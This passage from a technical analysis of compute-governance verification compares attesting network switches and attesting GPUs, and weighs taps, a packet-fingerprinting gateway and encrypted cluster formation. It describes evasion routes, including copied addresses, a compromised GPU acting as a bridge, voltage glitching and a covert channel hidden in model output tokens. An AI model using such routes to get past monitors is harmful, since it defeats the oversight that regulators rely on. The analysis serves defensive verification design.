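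Buying switches from another maker removes more of the shared causes than any of these steps. If the leaf switches in the example cluster came from a different company, each link to a GPU's card would have one witness with a different signing authority and different firmware. But Arista and Cisco are American, so buying their switches instead of NVIDIA's would not reassure a state that worries about American law.

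A more useful mix for rival states would pair an NVIDIA card with a Chinese switch. If the operator or either government falsified the records at one end, they would not match those at the other, and both states would see an alarm. Each state would need to trust only its own equipment. However, an American AI company might not agree to install Chinese switches.

NVLink is harder to diversify, because NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the switches. NVLink Fusion, a programme it launched in 2025, lets other companies connect their own processors or accelerators to NVLink. Late that year, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it and Intel would develop custom data centre and PC products using NVLink. In 2026, it announced a Fusion partnership with the chip designer Marvell.

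If a rack used NVLink Fusion to connect another company's accelerators, each link would have a witness made by a company other than NVIDIA. How much this helped would depend on who certified the accelerators' keys and how much of their NVLink circuitry came from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA supplied the part of the chip that identifies the neighbour, a single fault or compromise at NVIDIA could still affect both ends of the link. UALink, the open alternative, would not give one company control of the standard.

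| Remedy | Signing authority | Common firmware | One government's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own certificates | Reduces dependence | No effect | Little effect |
| Open root of trust | No effect unless the certificates also change | Lets outsiders review part of it | Helps if outsiders can check the chips |
| Reproducible firmware | No effect | Makes flaws easier to find | Makes secret changes harder |
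| Another maker's switches | Separate | Mostly separate | Helps only if the maker is in another country |
| NVLink Fusion | Depends on who certifies the partner's chips | Partly separate | Depends on the partner |

### Devices that the verifier supplies

A verifier could also avoid relying on the supplier by bringing its own equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification that it calls largely independent, and identifies untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for the layer built into AI chips. Another layer uses network taps, which both sides have vetted, to intercept data passing between chips. Inspectors could add some kinds of tap to existing clusters, but the strongest kinds would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

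These taps are mainly meant to check whether the chips are doing the work the operator declared. The check requires readable data, so if the links were encrypted, the verifier would again depend on keys held inside NVIDIA's devices.

Encryption would be less of a problem for a tap that reported only topology, since switches need readable addresses to forward packets. In the example cluster, inspectors could tap one uplink from each of the 16 leaf switches. If the switches spread each GPU's traffic over all 72 uplinks, even these 16 taps would probably pick up packets from an undeclared rack. The evidence would not depend on reports from NVIDIA's firmware. An operator could still give the undeclared devices copied addresses, or send their data through a declared server.

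Mutual vetting of each tap would raise the same question of whether a chip matches its design. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids this because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. It sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world and works as follows:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
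2. The gateway uses these shared random numbers to overwrite fields in each packet's header that could carry a hidden message.
3. It holds the packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets and sends the verifier only the hashes.
5. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of what the other side's components send.
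6. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the original data in a secure facility, which checks that the declared work would have produced it.

The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them. Each side can buy its own processors from suppliers it trusts. The verifier doesn't need to check every hash, because 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records.

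The design has only been simulated, in Python, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, though other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at full speed. The designers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Some data could still leak out. When a language model generates text, tiny numerical differences between runs leave room to hide about 0.1 bits of a message per token, by the designers' estimate (a token is a short piece of text). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could secretly send 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster could send only about 230 kilobits per second, so it would need about 19 hours to send a single 2-gigabyte update from a low-bandwidth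 training run like Covenant-72B.

The gateway would therefore make it much harder for a cluster of this size to take part secretly in training elsewhere, the case where link records are weakest. But it does not limit hidden incoming data, so the cluster could receive updates quickly while sending its own slowly.

The gateway does not examine the network inside the building, and its designers leave internal taps to later work.

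## Is attesting the fabric easier than attesting every chip?

A cluster has far fewer switches than chips, which is a real advantage of starting with the network rather than attesting every GPU, but only for one of the cluster's two networks. The other two arguments for starting with the network are that operators already collect the wiring data and that switches already measure their software when they start, but both hold for chips as well.

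### Fewer devices, except inside the rack

In a non-blocking network, every endpoint can send at full speed at once. With two layers of switches, each endpoint uses three switch ports, one facing it on a leaf, one carrying its traffic up from the leaf, and one receiving that traffic on a spine. A third layer raises this to five. If each switch has k ports, there is one switch for every k/3 endpoints in a two-layer network and one for every k/5 in a three-layer network. A full two-layer network has k²/2 endpoints and 3k/2 switches, and a full three-layer network has k³/4 endpoints and 5k²/4 switches.

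| Ports per switch | Most endpoints, two layers | Endpoints per switch | Most endpoints, three layers | Endpoints per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 21.3 | 65,536 | 12.8 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 42.7 | 524,288 | 25.6 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 48 | 746,496 | 28.8 |

The example cluster has the best of these ratios, with each of its 24 switches covering 48 GPUs. Real designs can have much lower ratios. NVIDIA's GB200 design has 130 scale-out switches for the same number of GPUs, or about nine per switch.

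The NVLink network inside the rack needs far more switching than the scale-out network, because each GPU has 18 NVLink connections and only one scale-out port. NVIDIA lists six attesting components on each NVLink switch tray, so the 144 trays have 864 in total.

| Signers in the example cluster | Number | GPUs per signer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out switches | 24 | 48 |
| NVLink switch chips | 288 | 4 |
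| Attesting components in the NVLink switch trays | 864 | 1.3 |
| Network cards | 1,152 | 1 |
| GPUs | 1,152 | 1 |

If every switch signed, the verifier would collect 888 reports, 23% fewer than from the GPUs. Adding the network cards, which supply the second record for each link to a leaf switch, would bring the total to 2,040, or 77% more than from the GPUs.

Checking a signature takes little compute, so the number of reports matters less to the verifier's developers than the number of different report types. All 1,152 GPU reports have the same format and reference values, while the 888 switch reports come from six kinds of component with different firmware.

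The number of devices matters more for physical checks. If each device has one tamper-evident seal that takes an inspector five minutes to examine, checking the 24 scale-out switches would take two hours, and checking the 288 compute trays that hold the GPUs would take 24 hours.

The advantage may also shrink as scale-up networks grow. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists published systems that join 72 NVIDIA GPUs, 384 Huawei accelerators or 4,096 Google TPUs. Three of the Huawei systems would have as many accelerators as the example cluster, and the scale-out switches would record only the links between those three systems. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), electrical connections limit a scale-up network to roughly one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, but optical connections could extend it beyond 1,152. A cluster joined entirely by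 such an optical network could do all its training without a scale-out switch.

### Data already collected and software already measured

Operators have the wiring data, but it sits unsigned in management programs that they control. Chips also hold useful data that is unsigned and under the operator's control. Ansari notes that H100 GPUs already have counters for operations performed, NVLink and PCIe traffic, memory accesses and power, but rates them as the weakest option for metering a determined adversary, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. A switch's neighbour table is weak evidence for the same reasons.

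Measured boot doesn't favour switches either. The TPM in the example cluster's InfiniBand switches covers software only up to the kernel. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation key, like the network cards' keys, depends on its firmware, and Gu and colleagues describe how the chip's permanent identity key certifies the attestation key. The signed report also identifies the driver version, and on Hopper GPUs it has room for a list of neighbouring NVLink switches. A GPU's report is therefore closer to a topology statement than anything an InfiniBand switch signs today.

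The two routes also provide different evidence. Valid reports from 1,152 GPUs prove the declared chips exist, which would satisfy someone worried about smuggling. They don't show which racks work together or whether the operator left other chips off the list. Signed link records from the switches could show both for the equipment on that network, but they wouldn't identify the GPUs behind the network cards.

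Some rules need evidence that the scale-out switches can't supply. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers registering every cluster with at least 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. That usually means 17 chips or more. The paper estimates that someone using unregistered clusters to train a model with 10²⁵ operations would then need about five times as many clusters and pay roughly 50% more. But 17 chips fit into one rack, where NVLink connects them and the scale-out switches don't record how they are grouped. The evidence would have to come from the GPUs or from the 864 components in the switch trays.

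### Chips that limit their own connections

Attesting every chip could mean more than collecting reports. Several proposals would have the chips themselves restrict which other chips they work with.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the "fixed set" in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would work:

1. Somebody assembles a set of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it.
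2. Chips exchange data at full speed within the pod, but have very little bandwidth to anything outside it.
3. A root of trust protects the list of members, and the chips test for changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip.
4. If a test fails, the chips stop working.

The hard part is choosing the pod size and the bandwidth limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of 128 H100s. Meta used groups of that size, each holding one copy of the model, for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B. The aim is a pod large enough to run a big model efficiently but too small to train one. The bandwidth limit would rely on the fact that running a model takes less bandwidth between pods than training it. The paper calls its figures illustrative and bases them on data-parallel training alone. In the example cluster, a regulator would have to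 round 128 down to one rack or up to two.

Ansari discusses a stricter limit, from a request for comment by the US export control agency, of less than one gigabyte per second outside the pod. That equals eight gigabits per second, and Google's test of low-bandwidth training between regions needed only two to five. At the limit, one of Covenant-72B's two-gigabyte updates would take about two seconds to send. A limit low enough to stop this kind of training would probably also hinder ordinary uses such as loading data, and Ansari found no quantitative study of where to set it.

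*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects modest near-term benefits from fixed sets and calls their long-term value "increasingly questionable". It distinguishes two ways to enforce them: keeping pods physically apart and building limits into the chips. Ansari rates the chip version as speculative, and limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip as achievable in the near term. The version that could arrive first therefore relies on how the operator cables the building, so a verifier would need topology evidence to check it.

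The adjustable cap eliminates the predefined pod. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and authenticates other chips before exchanging data with them. It also enforces a maximum number of chips it can communicate with, which only a trusted party such as a regulator can change. The chips check the cap periodically, and if that party lowers it, they reduce or stop communication.

However, a cap on partners does not limit the size of a cluster. In a gradient ring, each GPU exchanges data with only two others, so 1,152 GPUs, or 100,000, could train together under a cap of two. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a cap on the total number of connected chips, which is what a regulator would want. But a chip that authenticates only its own partners, like a leaf switch, has information about only part of the cluster, so somebody would have to combine the chips' lists to count the total.

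### Encrypted cluster formation

The flexHEG proposals get around this by declaring the whole cluster before work starts. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, a flexHEG device puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an open-source chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how such devices would form a cluster:

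1. The operator declares a graph of which device may send data to which, with a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It gets their public keys. It can ask an outside authority, which returns an approval certificate with the keys and may set limits on bandwidth or time, or it can look the keys up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
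5. It encrypts that session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

With an outside authority in step 3, the regulator receives the topology as a by-product, and the chips enforce it. A device outside the graph gets no keys, so plugging it into a spare port achieves nothing. The graph shows which devices can communicate, regardless of the cabling, so moving an optical circuit switch's mirrors would not extend the cluster.

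Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because AI work often sends the same data to many chips. If every GPU in the example cluster exchanged data with every other, there would be 1,152 session keys and about 1.3 million encrypted copies to deliver. Petrie and Aarne warn that this delivery step could become significant in very large clusters. Sharing keys also weakens security, since one compromised device could imitate every sender whose key it holds, up to 1,151 others here, and read their traffic. To limit imitation, each device could occasionally sign a hash of its past traffic with its private key.

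The encryption itself looks affordable. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, so protecting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take:

900 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations) ≈ 3% of the chip's computing power

This is an order-of-magnitude figure, and dedicated hardware could do better.

This route doesn't always remove the need to protect the switches. NVIDIA's SHARP feature has switches add up gradients in transit to reduce traffic, so they must be able to read the gradients. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would also have to be flexHEG devices. An operator that wanted to keep SHARP on its scale-out network would therefore have to protect the 24 switches as well as the 1,152 GPUs, and each switch would hold many senders' keys.

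### How many devices an operator would have to compromise

With fewer signers, an operator would also have to corrupt fewer devices. The table shows the minimum it would have to corrupt, assuming that the switches and network cards sign link records and that the encrypting GPUs refuse all unapproved traffic.

| What the operator wants to hide | Link records | Reports from GPUs | GPUs that encrypt |
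|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared rack on idle leaf ports | 1 leaf switch | None | 1 GPU as a bridge |
| An undeclared rack when every port is in use | 1 leaf switch and 72 network cards | None | 1 GPU as a bridge |
| Small updates between two declared clusters, through approved storage | None | None | None |

Reports from GPUs alone are the weakest of the three, because the operator can leave the extra chips off the list and still send only genuine signatures. Link records work best when no port is idle.

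Encryption would stop a careless operator, but a determined one needs only a single compromised GPU to carry averaged gradients out of the approved group. The other 1,151 enclosures wouldn't prevent this, and each is another device the operator could try to break. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each one. An enclosure that destroys the chip when tampered with would at least make failed attempts expensive.

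In the last row, every record is true and every key approved, so the choice between fabric and chips makes no difference.

### Changes, repairs and costs

To produce signed link records, NVIDIA would have to extend the measurements on its InfiniBand switches to cover the program that reads the ports, and make that program sign its readings. This is probably a software update. The NVLink trays are harder because their roots of trust would need a reliable way to read the switch chips' ports.

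GPUs can report their identity without modification, but they would need to be modified to restrict their own connections. Of the methods Petrie and Aarne compare for adding this restriction, changing the chip or its circuit board gives the best security. Those changes would take one to four years to reach all leading designs, and older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Firmware changes are faster, but they rely on the chip's existing protections, and an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the signature check with a precisely timed change in voltage.

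Replacing the network card with a flexHEG version would avoid the wait for new GPUs, and a third party might be able to build the new card. The example cluster would need 1,152 of them, and they could not monitor the NVLink traffic inside each rack. Cloud companies that have designed their own cards would also have to give them up or adapt them, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

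If new hardware turns out to be necessary, a regulator could require an operator to replace 24 switches in the scale-out network and leave the GPUs in place.

Repairs also favour attesting the switches. If 3% of each kind of equipment failed in a year, the operator would replace fewer than one scale-out switch, about four NVLink switch trays and about 35 GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues say that, of the proposals, the fixed set handles replacements worst, because someone has to change a list of members that the design tries to make unchangeable. Encrypted cluster formation handles them more easily, since the operator declares a new graph and the devices look up new keys.

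Sealed enclosures add a problem of their own. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would be quicker to design than enclosing each chip, but with 72 GPUs and a 3% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is:

1 − 0.97⁷² ≈ 89%

About 14 of the 16 racks would therefore have a dead GPU within a year, and opening an enclosure to replace it would undermine the enclosure's purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare GPUs inside. They expect this to work better in a rack where every GPU connects to central switches than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

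Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong support from the top. If the hardware were integrated into the chip, every buyer of the chip would share that cost, including those who never train a large model. These buyers are at least a narrow group, since O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Network switches have many users outside AI, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how a regulator could enforce limits through networking equipment without affecting work unrelated to AI. Having switches sign a list of their neighbours would trouble those users much less than limiting connections, and a maker could leave the feature off by default.

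Governments could also share the cost. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, suggested public research funding and an incentive through export rules. Under the scheme CNAS (2024) proposed that December, the US Commerce Department would list security features, and chips that had them would be exempt from new export restrictions. This would reward chip makers but do little for switch makers, because the main export restrictions apply to the chips.

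### Chips for identity, switches for links

If a verifier already collects reports from all 1,152 GPUs, adding the 24 scale-out switches increases the number of signers by only 2%, whereas starting with the switches and adding the GPUs multiplies it by 49. For a verifier that already attests chips, the switches are worth the 24 extra reports because the two kinds of evidence have different gaps.

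| What the operator does | GPU reports | Scale-out link records |
|---|---|---|
| Sells 72 declared GPUs and puts undeclared accelerators behind the same cards | 72 signatures missing | Nothing unusual |
| Connects an undeclared rack to declared leaves | Nothing unusual | 72 live ports without a declared GPU |
| Builds a second cluster with its own switches | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

Inside the rack, the GPUs could do both jobs, because their lists of neighbouring switch chips would cover every NVLink port in a full rack. If the GPUs filled in those lists, the verifier would not need the 864 reports from the switch trays.

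The weak point is still the lack of proof of which network card serves which GPU. Reports from the 1,152 cards would double the number of signers without providing that proof. A cautious verifier could start with the GPUs and the 24 switches, and request reports from the cards only where the port and GPU counts disagree. This would miss an operator that swapped accelerators while keeping the declared GPUs switched on elsewhere, so the verifier would also need inspections.

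Some inspection is likely in any case. CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre AI chip, and argued that tamper-evident hardware could be enough where someone can occasionally examine it. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEG devices to need occasional inspections too, along with a registry of who owns each device and where it is. An inspector checking the chips can look at 24 switches on the same visit.

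Encrypted cluster formation could in time make the switch records unnecessary, because it gives a regulator an enforced topology from the chips alone. But it governs only chips that have the feature, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips would stay useful at the frontier for years after manufacturers began work on it. An operator could fill several racks with older GPUs and train on them without encryption or a request for approval. If those racks used the declared scale-out network, its switch records would still have to account for every port the racks occupied.
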